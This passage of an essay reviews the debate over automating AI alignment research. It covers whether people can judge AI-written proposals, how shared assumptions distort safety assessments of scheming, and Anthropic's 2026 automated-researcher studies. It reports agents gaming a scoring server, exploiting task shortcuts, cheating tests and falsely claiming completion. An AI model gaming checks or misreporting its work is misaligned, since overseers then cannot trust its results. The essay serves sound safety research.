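1. They need practice to recognise good work and to produce examples for training AIs.
2. They need to find out how hard the problem is, in case the right decision is not to deploy the AIs at all.
3. They have to give the first AIs a good start, because later AIs may build on their mistakes.

DiGiovanni argues that all three apply to s-risks too. He still thinks alignment research is probably more likely to make a difference to alignment than s-risk research is to s-risks, but he thinks people exaggerate the gap. One person replied that they already discount alignment research for this reason.

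One important difference is that people need some alignment before they can trust AI help with anything, so they can't leave that part to AIs. But this applies only to the work needed to reach an alignment MVP. Someone who discounts s-risk research because AIs will do it later should equally discount any alignment research that can wait until after the MVP, including much of the work on a complete solution. A theorist can still reply with DiGiovanni's three reasons, or with Nesov's argument that unfinished theory helps direct the AIs.

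*We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* (2026) recommends a different response to the problems that would remain after alignment, which is to make it more likely that somebody solves them later. Getting even one of these problems wrong could be catastrophic, and there are several, so people are very unlikely to solve them all in time. One example DiGiovanni gives of work that seems hard to leave to AIs is making AI companies less likely to race each other.

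### What to do now, and what to leave for later

One comment on *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* divides the work worth doing before crunch time into three groups. The first is whatever people need to use AI researchers safely. The second is work that AI won't speed up much, such as very conceptual research and policy. The third is work that could, after a few years of effort, let AI help with a problem it otherwise couldn't help with much.

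Greenblatt's priorities from May 2026 are mostly in the first group. He wanted people to build better examples of misaligned models, test the systems that monitor AI agents, and develop ways to detect AIs running inside a company without permission. To prepare for hand-off, he wanted researchers to draft tests of whether it was likely to go well and start improving early versions of them. He also wanted to make AIs better at conceptual research. When someone objected that this could justify speeding up AI capabilities, he partly agreed but thought the overall effect would be small. He said people should also consider whether AI companies would make the same improvements anyway.

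It's harder to say what belongs in the second group. *Will we get automated alignment research*, from around the beginning of 2026, scores ten research areas from 1 to 10 on how much automation is likely to speed them up. The five safety areas average 5.2 and the five capabilities areas 6.5. Alignment theory scores lowest at 4.0, compared with 4.8 for scalable oversight and 5.5 for interpretability. The scores combine the author's ratings with those of language models, after about a week of thinking, so the decimals don't mean much.

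Alignment theory scores 10 out of 10 for needing little computing power, but between 1 and 3 for everything else, such as task length and the quality of feedback. Without the computing power rating, its overall score would drop to about 1.6. So AI may do little for theory for a while and then, if it becomes good at theory, speed it up enormously. The delay is a reason for people to work on theory now, but a few months of AI work could later overtake what they do.

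In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, written in March, Africa (2026) expected AI to take over nearly all well-specified technical work within 6 to 12 months. Open-ended work within a field, such as designing a new experiment, would follow more slowly. Formalisation, which means turning a vague worry into a precise question, would become perhaps twice as fast but not change dramatically within 18 months. He suspected that deciding which research directions matter would be the last thing AI automates.

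His example of formalisation is defining "deceptive alignment" well enough to write a test for it and be confident that it measures the right thing. An AI can suggest twenty definitions, but he thinks a person still has to choose the one that matches the original concern. He admits that the numerical evidence for this is "thin". He also tentatively expected AI to automate well-defined mathematics 6 to 12 months later than well-defined experimental work, so human researchers would stay essential for longer in theoretical work.

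Africa concludes that safety organisations should stop hiring and funding people mainly to implement other people's ideas, and should instead look for researchers with good judgement and build tools that let them direct many AIs. This is sensible if human and AI work multiply each other's value. But people don't start out with good judgement, and Paleka points out that it's hard to gain experience without doing hands-on work. An organisation that stops employing people to run experiments may have trouble finding experienced researchers a few years later.

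Sources agree more about preparation. *Will we get automated alignment research* recommends that people write detailed research proposals, publish notes on failed experiments, and leave engineering-heavy work to future AIs. It also suggests that companies use each new model for safety research for a month before using it to improve capabilities. In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, Marius Hobbhahn wants people to start automating the safety procedures humans have already designed, without waiting for AIs that can do the whole research process.

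*Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* quotes Greenblatt's rough estimate of what such preparation could be worth. In a quite optimistic scenario, AI might triple the pace of safety work for one year and make it ten times faster for another. But safety researchers might lose half the benefit, partly because they take time to fit the new systems into their work. He estimated that they would still gain about six extra years of progress, so preventing even a third of the loss would add about two more.

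The case for early theory is easiest to state for the third group, turning vague problems into checkable ones. Suppose, for illustration, that one person would need four years to find the right definitions for a problem and another 16 to answer the questions that follow from them. If AIs can answer those questions 30 times faster, they need about six months. If crunch time lasts a year, that leaves six months for work on the definitions, so people must have done the first three and a half years of that work beforehand. They also have to choose definitions that capture the real problem, or the AIs will spend their six months answering the wrong questions.

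## Whether people can tell good alignment research from bad

Somebody has to notice if AIs spend their six months answering the wrong questions. Jan Leike's plan depended on telling good research from bad, because he imagined sampling as many as a million alignment ideas from a language model and keeping the best. When he shared the plan on a forum in 2022, in *[Link] A minimal viable product for alignment*, commenters argued about whether anyone could pick out the best idea.

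John Wentworth thought the plan ignored the main problem. If developers select proposals that look promising to a human reviewer, they also select for proposals that fool the reviewer. In *Why Agent Foundations?* he had compared this selection to Instagram food, such as an elaborate milkshake that looks beautiful in photos but tastes mediocre.

Paul Christiano replied that the size of the problem depends on the field. In mathematics, people can recognise a good idea far more easily than they can produce one, even before anyone has stated the theorem formally. In some other fields, everything depends on complicated judgements. He put alignment somewhere in the middle, and thought some parts of it were much easier to judge than others.

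Wentworth answered that people can judge work easily only where they already have robust formulations of what they are studying, and that alignment has none yet. Christiano didn't accept this either, because he thought recognising a robust formulation is much easier than finding one. He said that recognising good work can be hard but still easier than producing it.

### The case that checking is easier

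Leike argued more fully in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. Computers can quickly check proposed answers to many problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Football fans can see who is winning without being able to play well themselves, and people can compare smartphones they could never build. But without laboratory equipment, people can't tell whether a nutritional supplement works, and Leike notes that sellers often flood such markets with poor products. He also gave some exceptions. For example, it's easier to write your own signature than to judge whether a squiggle is yours.

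Leike's evidence about research comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper for it usually takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Yet reviewing committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time, which he called an incredibly high rate given how little effort the reviewers put in.

The figure is less impressive once we allow for chance. If two committees each accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would agree 0.25² + 0.75² = 62.5% of the time. The real committees' agreement was a little under two fifths of the way from there to 100%. Two committees with the same blind spot would also agree when they both misjudged a bad paper. Leike said his claim held at least for writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS, whether or not the paper advances human knowledge.

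In the 2022 thread, Leike agreed with Wentworth that people would eventually find it very difficult to tell good AI-written proposals from ones that only look good. He thought people probably couldn't reject every bad proposal without help, though he wasn't certain of this for the first useful systems. If they could, training on human feedback should in principle be enough for an alignment MVP. He was fairly optimistic about a weaker claim, that people with AI assistance can judge proposals better than they can produce them. In one of OpenAI's early experiments, a model that wrote critiques helped people find 50% more flaws than they found alone, although the task wasn't hard for people in the first place.

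Leike pointed out that wrongly accepting a bad proposal is much worse than wrongly rejecting a good one, because an AI can always write more. Suppose 1% of proposals are good, and a reviewer accepts half of the good ones and one in a thousand of the bad ones. About 83% of the accepted proposals will be good. Now suppose developers train the AI on this reviewer's verdicts until its bad proposals are so convincing that the reviewer, though no less competent, accepts one in ten of them. If 1% of the proposals are still good, less than 5% of the accepted ones will be.

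Another commenter doubted that people review even one another's work well. They thought informal arguments with hidden flaws convince people too easily, and cited the history of philosophy and cryptography as evidence. Christiano replied that people can still recognise a good encryption system more easily than they can invent one. He thought many historical failures had fairly obvious gaps, which would have prompted people to search for something better if AI labour had made searching easy.

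The commenter then asked how much of the work behind AES, a widely used encryption standard, had gone into learning what a good system looks like. They guessed that designing AES took perhaps a tenth as much effort as discovering the kinds of attack it had to resist. Nobody has yet proved AES secure. The comparison is a good reply to Leike because the time a reviewer spends on one proposal can be a tiny part of the work needed to check it. The NeurIPS reviewers' 12 hours likewise leave out the decades their field spent learning how to run and interpret experiments. The commenter considered cryptography easier than alignment and thought philosophy was probably the closer comparison.

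### How many persuasive proposals are correct?

One participant put Wentworth's objection in numbers. Of all possible texts of 10,000 bits, or about half a page, perhaps 2²⁰⁰ are alignment proposals that look promising to a human reviewer, and 2¹⁰⁰ of those are correct. An AI that picked a promising proposal at random would be right less than once in 10³⁰ tries. To narrow the promising proposals to the correct ones, developers need 100 bits of selection for correctness, where each bit halves the remaining candidates. They can't get those bits by selecting harder for proposals that look promising, since all the candidates already do.

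Longer reviews would help, but perhaps not enough. A reply suggested that 2³⁰⁰ proposals might pass a quick check during training, 2²⁵⁰ might pass a day of review by Christiano, and 2¹⁵⁰ might pass five years of it. If 2¹⁰⁰ are correct, there would still be about a quadrillion persuasive proposals for each correct one after five years.

Christiano objected that most of the persuasive documents a person could write are wrong too, yet people do produce good work. Wentworth answered that a human author knows how they arrived at a proposal and can trust that process, and that good researchers can show others their whole line of thought, which is harder for a person to fake than a conclusion. He didn't expect this to protect people nearly as well from an AI, whose real reasoning may be very different from the reasoning it presents.

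Christiano thought he and Wentworth would learn more by imagining delegating work to sociopathic humans than by counting documents. He agreed that when a review is short, fooling the reviewer is obviously easier than doing good work. But he expected good work to quickly become the easier option as reviews got longer and well-informed critics joined in. He also thought it was obviously wrong to claim that a reviewer's skill makes no difference until it is nearly perfect. Wentworth agreed that this was a crux of their disagreement, and they did not pursue it further.

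The count treats all promising proposals as equally likely to come up. Let *B* be the number of promising proposals and *C* the number of those that are correct. Let *g* be the average chance that an AI writes any particular correct one, and *b* the average chance that it writes any particular wrong one. The chance that a promising proposal is correct is then

*P* = *Cg* / (*Cg* + (*B* − *C*)*b*).

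With the numbers above, *P* reaches one half only if *g* is about 2¹⁰⁰ times *b*. The person who proposed the count thought truthful human researchers already achieve something like this ratio, because they don't draw their ideas at random from everything persuasive. So the argument shows that reviewers need to know how the AI arrives at its proposals as well as how good they look, but it doesn't show that AI research has to fail.

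Training for approval can push *g* and *b* in the wrong direction. One commenter suggested having AIs imitate existing alignment research instead, which would add no pressure to fool anybody. AIs trained this way might be useful for routine work, but there isn't much alignment research to imitate, and researchers disagree about how much of it is good.

An older experiment on mathematical word problems, described in *Goodhart's Law example*, shows what happens to a plan like Leike's when the reviewer is imperfect. One model wrote many solutions to each problem, and another chose the one it rated highest. The results improved up to about 400 solutions per problem, then got worse, because a larger search turned up more wrong solutions that the second model rated highly. With 3,200 solutions, taking a vote among the 30 highest-rated worked better than trusting the top one. The models were weak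 by today's standards, and the exact turning point doesn't carry over to alignment. But the researchers could see when searching further began to hurt because they knew the right answers. Someone choosing the best of a million alignment proposals would have no known answers to check against to find that point.

### Judging how the work was done

Carlsmith separates evaluating a piece of work from evaluating the process that produced it. Someone checking a string theory textbook could try to follow the physics, or look into the writers' reputations and how other physicists reviewed the book. Most people use both kinds of evidence. For example, a detective may believe Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob doesn't seem capable of inventing it. If Bob were superintelligent, the same alibi would be much weaker evidence.

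This explains why people might be able to evaluate one another's alignment research but not an AI's, even if the two looked equally good. A colleague may make honest mistakes, but other researchers usually have good reason to think the colleague was trying to get it right. Carlsmith thinks evidence of an AI's intentions may be harder to get, so people would have to examine the work itself more thoroughly.

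To judge whether an AI will do well on work people can't check, researchers can study how it behaves as tasks become harder. Suppose people can mark answers to physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. Researchers can train an AI only on level 1 and test it on level 2, which gives them some evidence of how it might do on level 3. They can also look inside the AI for signs of what it is trying to do. The physics test doesn't work on a scheming AI that manipulates the evidence, so Carlsmith thinks detecting and preventing scheming is especially important. If researchers can do that, he expects studies of behaviour to be extremely powerful even if they can't see much of what happens inside the models.

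AIs can also help people examine the work itself, for instance by splitting it into smaller questions or by debating its weak points. Carlsmith doubts that this always works. He can't see how a huge team of average online gig workers could evaluate new string theory, however someone divided the job. But an alignment MVP only has to match top human experts, so the gap in expertise between it and its reviewers would be much smaller.

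### Three kinds of research

How much help reviewers need also depends on what they are reviewing. Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds according to how people judge it.

In the first, people mostly check whether a number went up or down. Capabilities research is known for this, since a developer can measure how well a model predicts text from the internet. Some alignment research works the same way, such as Anthropic's study of ten measurable failures, one of which is a model agreeing with a false belief the user has stated.

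Carlsmith calls the second kind normal science. Reviewers ask whether an experiment was well designed, what the result means and which new predictions follow from it. These questions are less clear-cut, but he thinks people have a good record of answering them in fields like biology and physics. He credits this to scientists continually testing their ideas against the world and being able to check mathematical arguments reliably, even by hand. He thinks fields are weaker where researchers can't do both, as in economics, where they often can't run controlled experiments.

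The last kind is conceptual research, which people have to judge mainly by thinking because they can't rely on experiment or proof. Carlsmith's examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate. He thinks people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement and making clear progress in these areas.

He believes a lot of alignment research is normal science, so he is fairly optimistic about automating it. Automated researchers could then do a huge amount of work on evaluation itself, such as testing methods for helping human reviewers, studying how AIs generalise to tasks that nobody can mark, and improving techniques for detecting scheming. He hopes people could use the results to automate conceptual research safely too.

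The plan sensibly begins with the work that people can check best. But it depends on tests of conceptual judgement that somebody can mark. Researchers can test whether a debate between AIs helps people answer physics questions, because those questions have known answers. They would then have to decide whether debate also works on a question such as what it means for an AI's values to be good enough, and that decision is itself conceptual. Carlsmith replied to a similar worry by saying that people do have to work out what they are trying to measure, but they can do so while looking at "rich empirical feedback loops", which philosophers usually lack.

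Carlsmith also finds it somewhat reassuring that other fields share this problem. Companies want AIs to cure cancer and devise business strategies, and they will need ways to evaluate that work too. But he warns that misjudging the safety of a powerful AI, unlike misjudging a training run, may leave a company no chance to try again. He adds that companies might automate AI research first and get to biology only after their AIs have become much more dangerous.

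### Judgements that people get wrong

Bowkis and colleagues are less hopeful, including about work Carlsmith would count as normal science. They call a task crisp if experts reliably agree on the answer, as they do about a mathematical proof. A task is fuzzy if its standards are unclear and reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Almost anybody can say whether there's a bus in a photograph, even though nobody can write down exactly what makes something look like a bus. Bowkis and colleagues worry about the fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

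Alignment involves many of these because researchers can't directly measure what they care about. Nobody can safely put a powerful AI in a position to do serious harm to see whether it does. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how well the results apply to the AI they are worried about. Somebody also has to combine all the results into an overall safety assessment and decide which lines of research deserve more resources.

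Even work that looks clear-cut involves many small judgements. An AI agent that tests another model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, design the situations, interpret what the model did and decide how to present the results. People may make the largest decisions themselves at first, but they will base them on thousands of smaller ones that they never see.

Human scientists also make serious errors of judgement. Physicists in the nineteenth century widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, although they had no good evidence for it. They gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's work on special relativity in 1905. Physicists corrected this error because they kept testing their ideas. Bowkis and colleagues note that psychologists have corrected their mistakes less well, since their hypotheses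 are harder to verify. Alignment researchers could do worse than either group, because a company that trusts an over-optimistic assessment may deploy a misaligned AI before anyone finds the error.

This argument applies most strongly to errors that matter only once a dangerous AI is in use. Alignment researchers can catch many other mistakes by trying a method on the next model and seeing that it doesn't work. But a safety assessment is mostly about errors that researchers can't catch this way.

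### Why an AI's errors may be harder to spot

People writing safety assessments without AI would make mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect the mistakes in automated research to be harder to find:

1. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice, so the remaining errors will tend to be the ones they miss.
2. AIs may make mistakes that no human would. An agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", for example, and so tell the model what the test is for. A reviewer who has only worked with people may not think to check for that.
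3. Many agents share the same weights and training data, so their errors are more likely to agree with one another.
4. AIs can produce far more research than people, which makes it harder to see how all the results depend on each other. Reviewers may also feel pressure to hurry.
5. A solution for superintelligence may rest on concepts or arguments that people can't follow at all.

These are arguments rather than measurements, and they don't all apply at the same time. The point about human approval is Wentworth's objection again, and it should be weaker for an AI that developers trained in some other way. Arguments beyond human understanding are mainly a problem for the later stages of automation, while Carlsmith's MVP only has to work at the level of top human experts. Strange mistakes like the file name may become familiar with practice, and people can have software look for the ones they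 know about. It's much less clear how to solve the problem of shared errors.

The problem could get worse when AIs also invent the measures. At present, people usually decide what to measure, and agents try to improve the score. If an agent proposes a subtly flawed measure and reviewers accept it, every later project that uses it will have the same flaw.

### Ten papers and one shared assumption

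Sound papers can still lead to a bad safety assessment if they share an assumption. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that the next AI isn't scheming, but that all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave.

Say there is a 20% chance that the AI is scheming, which is odds of 1 to 4. Each of the ten papers reports a reassuring result that a non-scheming AI would always produce and a scheming AI would produce half the time. Each result therefore halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the final odds are

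¼ × (½)¹⁰ ≈ 0.00024,

or a probability of about 0.02%. Most people would call that very safe.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, and that if it is, all ten results would look reassuring whether or not the AI was scheming. The odds become

¼ × [0.9 × (½)¹⁰ + 0.1] ≈ 0.025,

which is a probability of about 2.5%. This is a hundred times the first estimate, although no individual paper has changed. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the assumption is wrong. Gillen's point about safety measures that fail together works the same way, but here the people writing the assessment may not know that they have a problem.

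Some shared assumptions are easy to spot, as when two papers use the same interpretability technique. Others could come from the AIs' training, from biases that human reviewers have in common, or from methods used across the field. Comparing the papers in pairs may not reveal them. For example, studies A and B might each have a 50% chance of a hidden flaw, independently of each other, while C is flawed exactly when A and B are both flawed or both sound. Knowing whether one study is flawed wouldn't help you predict whether another is. Yet the chance that all three are flawed would be one in four, twice what it would be if all three were fully independent.

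Basing the assessment on a few key papers would let people study them and their assumptions properly, but if an agent chose the papers, everyone would have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having agents produce a small number of new studies that capture the findings of the larger body of research. A separate agent would try to predict the conclusions of the original research from the new studies alone, and the developers would score the studies by how accurate its predictions were. This would give people much less to read. The method wouldn't help if the original papers were all wrong for the same reason, because the best summary of them would repeat the mistake.

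Engineers who assess the safety of other systems use a method that may be more useful here. They draw a network of the claims in a safety case and estimate how each one depends on the others. Anyone drawing the network still wouldn't know the probability that a shared assumption is false, but they would have to write the assumption down and estimate that probability.

### Training AIs to make better judgements

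If reviewers can't reliably catch these errors, developers need AIs that make fewer of them. Direct human feedback won't be enough, because the people giving it are often wrong on these tasks. Bowkis and colleagues see two main alternatives and think neither is ready.

The first is to train AIs on tasks that people can check and hope the skill carries over to tasks they can't. Some people expect this to happen as developers train AIs on a wider range of checkable tasks, and AIs are already good at writing, which is a fuzzy task. Bowkis and colleagues reply that readers can easily tell whether writing is good, so developers could train for it directly. AIs' success at writing is therefore weak evidence about tasks where people's judgement is poor.

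Developers might choose a training task closer to the real one, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, hoping that the AI would learn enough about models to design a better test. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, an AI could get very good at predicting their results and still know little about honesty. To find out whether the skill had carried over, people would have to judge the new test the AI designed, which they couldn't do in the first place. The alternative is a theory of generalisation good enough to predict whether the skill would carry over without checking, and nobody has one yet.

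The second is scalable oversight. People could divide a hard question into smaller ones, answer those, and combine the answers. Some of the smaller questions will still be hard. For example, experts could easily disagree about how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to the AI that a company wants to deploy. The method helps if people judge the smaller questions better than the original one, but researchers don't yet know how often that is true in alignment.

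Combining the answers is the harder part. In the usual form of debate, a claim follows by deduction from smaller claims, so a judge can settle the whole question by checking the one disputed step. A safety assessment instead combines probabilities. In the example above, each of the ten probabilities was reasonable, so a judge who looked only at the smaller questions would have approved them all and still ended up a hundred times too confident. Existing methods of scalable oversight don't handle this problem well.

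Better human reviewing would help too. Bowkis and colleagues suggest choosing and training the judges carefully, and making agents point out the decisions that matter most. They don't think this will be enough, because human judgement is limited. But companies could start immediately, and doing so would show them how large the remaining problem is.

### Misleading work by current agents

AI agents already produce misleading work quite often. Bowkis and colleagues cite convincing but false mathematical proofs and agents that overstate how complete their work is. On coding tasks that were impossible to do properly, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lied about having completed the task in 29% of samples.

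Those rates don't measure how often the agents mislead people in ordinary work, and both companies have since released stronger models. But impossible tasks are a fair test for alignment research. Nobody knows in advance which alignment problems can be solved, so a useful AI researcher has to be willing to report that it failed to find a solution. Bowkis and colleagues say this kind of behaviour seems to get worse as tasks get harder, but that people can still catch many of the errors fairly easily.

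Agents that work in teams might also pick up bad habits from each other. A shared assumption linked the results in the ten-paper calculation, but contact between agents could link results too, and testing each agent separately wouldn't reveal this. Checks by a second group of agents may also be less useful than they appear if the checkers can see how the first group got its results.

Wei Dai thinks innocent mistakes by AIs doing alignment research may be a more serious problem than visible misbehaviour, such as cheating on tests. Dai distinguishes an AI that doesn't try very hard, because it cares more about appearing to succeed, from one that tries hard but isn't good enough at difficult alignment problems. People notice the lack of effort even on fairly easy tasks, so companies have a reason to fix it, but people may not notice the lack of ability. Companies that fix only the lack of effort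 could end up with AIs that seem well aligned and sincerely offer wrong solutions that look right to everyone, including the AIs themselves.

An honest but incompetent AI is much better than a dishonest one, since it will truthfully answer questions about its work, including how confident it is. But it can't warn people about a flaw it doesn't see. In Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Dai discussed a related worry with Fin Moorhouse, that AIs' philosophical and strategic competence will lag dangerously behind their abilities in coding, maths and science. In Carlsmith's terms, they would become excellent at improving numbers and good at normal science while remaining poor at conceptual research. They could then produce a lot of work that depends on conceptual judgements nobody had got right.

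### What to work on

People who agree with Leike that checking is easier should measure how much easier it is, and for which kinds of alignment research. His plan needs this more than it needs another method for producing ideas. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two sources of test questions. Researchers could give non-experts questions that experts can answer reliably, and see whether AI assistance brings the non-experts to the right answer. They could also take completed research projects that are too recent for an AI to have seen in training, and compare its judgements with what the projects eventually found. Both tests would work for normal science but would be harder to set up for conceptual research, where experts often disagree and projects may never reach a clear result.

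In the scheming calculation, the risk was 2.46% with ten papers and a 10% chance that their shared assumption was false. Another ten papers of the same kind would reduce it only to 2.44%, while one equally strong result that didn't rely on the assumption would reduce it to about 1.25%. If researchers instead tested the assumption and reduced the chance that it was false from 10% to 1%, the risk would fall to about 0.27%. AI makes it easy to produce the extra ten papers, so a human researcher's year is probably better spent looking for the shared assumption.

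Wentworth's side of the argument supports only some theoretical work. If people can judge work well only where they have robust formulations, then finding those formulations would make research done by AI easier to check and bring a complete solution closer. But theorists can't assume that others will recognise a correct formulation. As Leike pointed out, AI developers would have to evaluate a human's solution before they used it, and many theorists expect those developers to be bad at evaluating an AI's solution. A theorist who takes this seriously should spend part of the year working out what experiment or proof could show that their idea is wrong.

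If people will never be able to judge alignment research well enough to rely heavily on it, whoever produces it, that is a strong reason to favour slowing or stopping AI development over either kind of research. Carlsmith thinks automated research could still help in that case by producing evidence that the situation is dangerous. That evidence should be easier to check than a safety assessment, since one confirmed case of an AI scheming is enough to show that the AI isn't safe.

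## What automated alignment researchers have achieved

In 2026 Anthropic published two experiments in which AI agents did alignment research, from proposing a method to testing it. Both used problems where a score measures how well a method works, which is the kind of research Carlsmith expected to be easiest to automate. The agents raised the scores substantially, and some also cheated.

### A strong student with a weak teacher

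People may eventually have to supervise AIs that are smarter than they are. Researchers can't test that directly yet, so they study weak-to-strong supervision, in which a small model stands in for the human and a larger one for the smarter AI. The small model labels some examples, many of them incorrectly, and the larger model learns from those labels. If it copies the small model, it learns the mistakes too. But it may already be capable enough to infer the correct labels and end up performing much better than the small model.

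In their April study, Wen and colleagues measured this with the "performance gap recovered":

PGR = (*s* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*).

Here *w* is the weak teacher's accuracy, *s* is the student's accuracy after learning from the teacher, and *c* is the student's accuracy after learning from correct labels instead. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% with correct labels, reaching 70% with the teacher's labels gives a PGR of 0.5.

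The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem. Each had its own workspace, shared its findings and code with the others, and sent predictions to a server that returned a score. After five days and 800 combined hours, they reached a PGR of 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

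If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent 112 hours between them, about a seventh of what the agents spent. They were also tuning known methods, while the agents could invent new ones, so 0.23 isn't the best that people could do. The comparison is fairer on cost, since $18,000 buys 120 hours of human research at the $150 an hour Anthropic paid in its August study.

People could still understand the agents' methods. One method, which scored 0.75, kept only half of the examples, mainly those whose labels best fitted which examples the strong model treated as similar. Wen and colleagues found this idea rather alien, but understanding and verifying the agents' solutions took them far less time than coming up with them would have. This supports Leike's claim that checking work is easier than producing it, at least for research with a clear score.

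In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), people gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction to start from, such as using interpretability or changing how much weight each example gets. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score. Agents given detailed instructions to follow a fixed sequence of steps did worse than agents that could run a small test first and change their plans.

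### Raising the score without solving the problem

The agents also found ways to score well without learning anything about weak-to-strong supervision. On maths problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. On coding problems, where the student had to judge whether a program was correct, an agent ran the programs and read off the results.

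Agents also exploited the scoring server to find correct answers. Each test question had two possible answers, so an agent could submit its predictions, change one and resubmit. If the score went up, the new answer was right. Agents used this method on the five answers they were least sure about. Others trained the same model many times from different random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best.

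None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when the researchers blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely tight, around ten in hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic disqualified the cheating entries it detected, so those entries don't account for the 0.97. But unlimited submissions also let agents that didn't cheat tune their methods to the test questions.

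Better evidence comes from tasks the agents hadn't worked on. The researchers applied two methods from the chat task to maths and coding, adjusting only the methods' settings. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human baseline. The second scored 0.75 on maths but made the student worse at coding. It relied heavily on the strong model's first guesses, which were poor for code.

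The researchers also tried one of the better methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems. The improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they set up the test badly, since they tried only one simple way of getting the model's opinion. One failed attempt is weak evidence, but this was the study's only test on a model that Anthropic sells.

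Researchers also need the correct answers to calculate PGR. Anthropic hopes a sufficiently general method would let researchers train agents to judge vaguer work, such as planning a research project. But they would have to trust the method on tasks where they can't calculate PGR, and the coding and Sonnet 4 results show that these methods aren't yet general enough for that.

### Ten failures with public tests

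The August study is closer to the daily work of an AI company's safety team. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models with two to seven billion parameters.

The agents worked in teams of five, one team per failure. Before they began, four other agents surveyed the existing research. Each researcher agent then repeated the following steps for up to 48 hours, or until progress stopped:

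1. It read the survey and the other agents' results, and chose a method.
2. It wrote a short paper explaining the method, which it couldn't change after seeing the result.
3. A monitoring model checked that the code matched the paper and followed the rules. For example, agents couldn't use test questions as training data or have the small model imitate a stronger one.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
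5. A separate program tested the trained model and posted its score for the whole team to see.

Each team tried to improve results on three to five tests at once. A method's score on each test was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which is lower when progress is uneven. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 5% of the gap on three tests would have an ordinary average of 55% but a geometric mean of only 32%. If it made no progress on one test, its overall score would be zero.

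The best methods made large improvements on some failures and modest ones on others:

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Games a measure of success | 96% |
| Deception | Says things it knows are false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with harmful requests that users have disguised | 67% |
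| Social bias | Lets someone's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secretive actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

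### Did the models stay capable?

A model can become safer by becoming useless, so every method also had to pass a capability check. The check used 300 general-knowledge questions, 200 maths problems and 200 prompts that test whether a model follows instructions. A method failed if the trained model scored below the original on any of the three sets and the two 95% confidence intervals didn't overlap.

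With only 200 prompts, this check allows a large loss. If the original model follows 70% of them and the trained one follows 60%, their intervals run from about 64% to 76% and from about 53% to 67%. These overlap, so the method passes despite a ten-point drop.

Instruction-following fell for all ten of the chosen methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Any one of these drops could be due to chance. But if training had no real effect and the ten results were independent, all ten would fall only about once in a thousand times. The results weren't fully independent, since some of the teams worked on the same original model. Still, the methods probably made the models somewhat worse at following instructions.

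The study's first version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, said in its abstract that the methods preserved general capability. The revised abstract says they "largely" preserved it, and the new title limits the claim to well-characterised failures.

### Tests the agents hadn't seen

For each failure, Chen and colleagues held out one test that the agents never saw. The highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on this test for all ten failures. The team then used the hidden test to choose one of the leading methods for each failure, and examined it in two more ways.

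The first was a behavioural audit with a tool called Petri. One AI invents new situations that might trigger the bad behaviour and talks to the model for up to five turns, then another AI rates the model's worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The chosen methods made the models safer in almost every comparison. This is stronger evidence than the hidden test, because nobody had used the audit to choose the methods. But AIs ran and judged the audit, and they could miss the same problems as the agents.

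The second was to use the same methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the originals. The largest increase was for power seeking, and the deception method went from a two-billion-parameter model to one 4.5 times larger. The improvements held in every case. The larger models had at most 14 billion parameters, so this is evidence about a modest increase in size, not about superintelligence. Anthropic also didn't test whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks.

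Having several tests was essential. When Chen and colleagues had a team work on a single prompt-injection test, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that test but only 2% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third (−12%). Three teams each worked on a single jailbreak test, and their methods made almost no difference on average to the tests they hadn't worked on.

Even with several tests, higher scores may not mean much safer models. On the prompt-injection audit, where lower is safer, the untrained model scored 8.7, a middling method 2.5 and the winning method 2.1. For deception, the winner did no better than a middling method. Chen and colleagues examined only four methods for each of these two failures, so they leave open whether the pattern is general. If it is, most of the agents' later work raised the scores without making the models much safer.

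### The agents against 28 researchers

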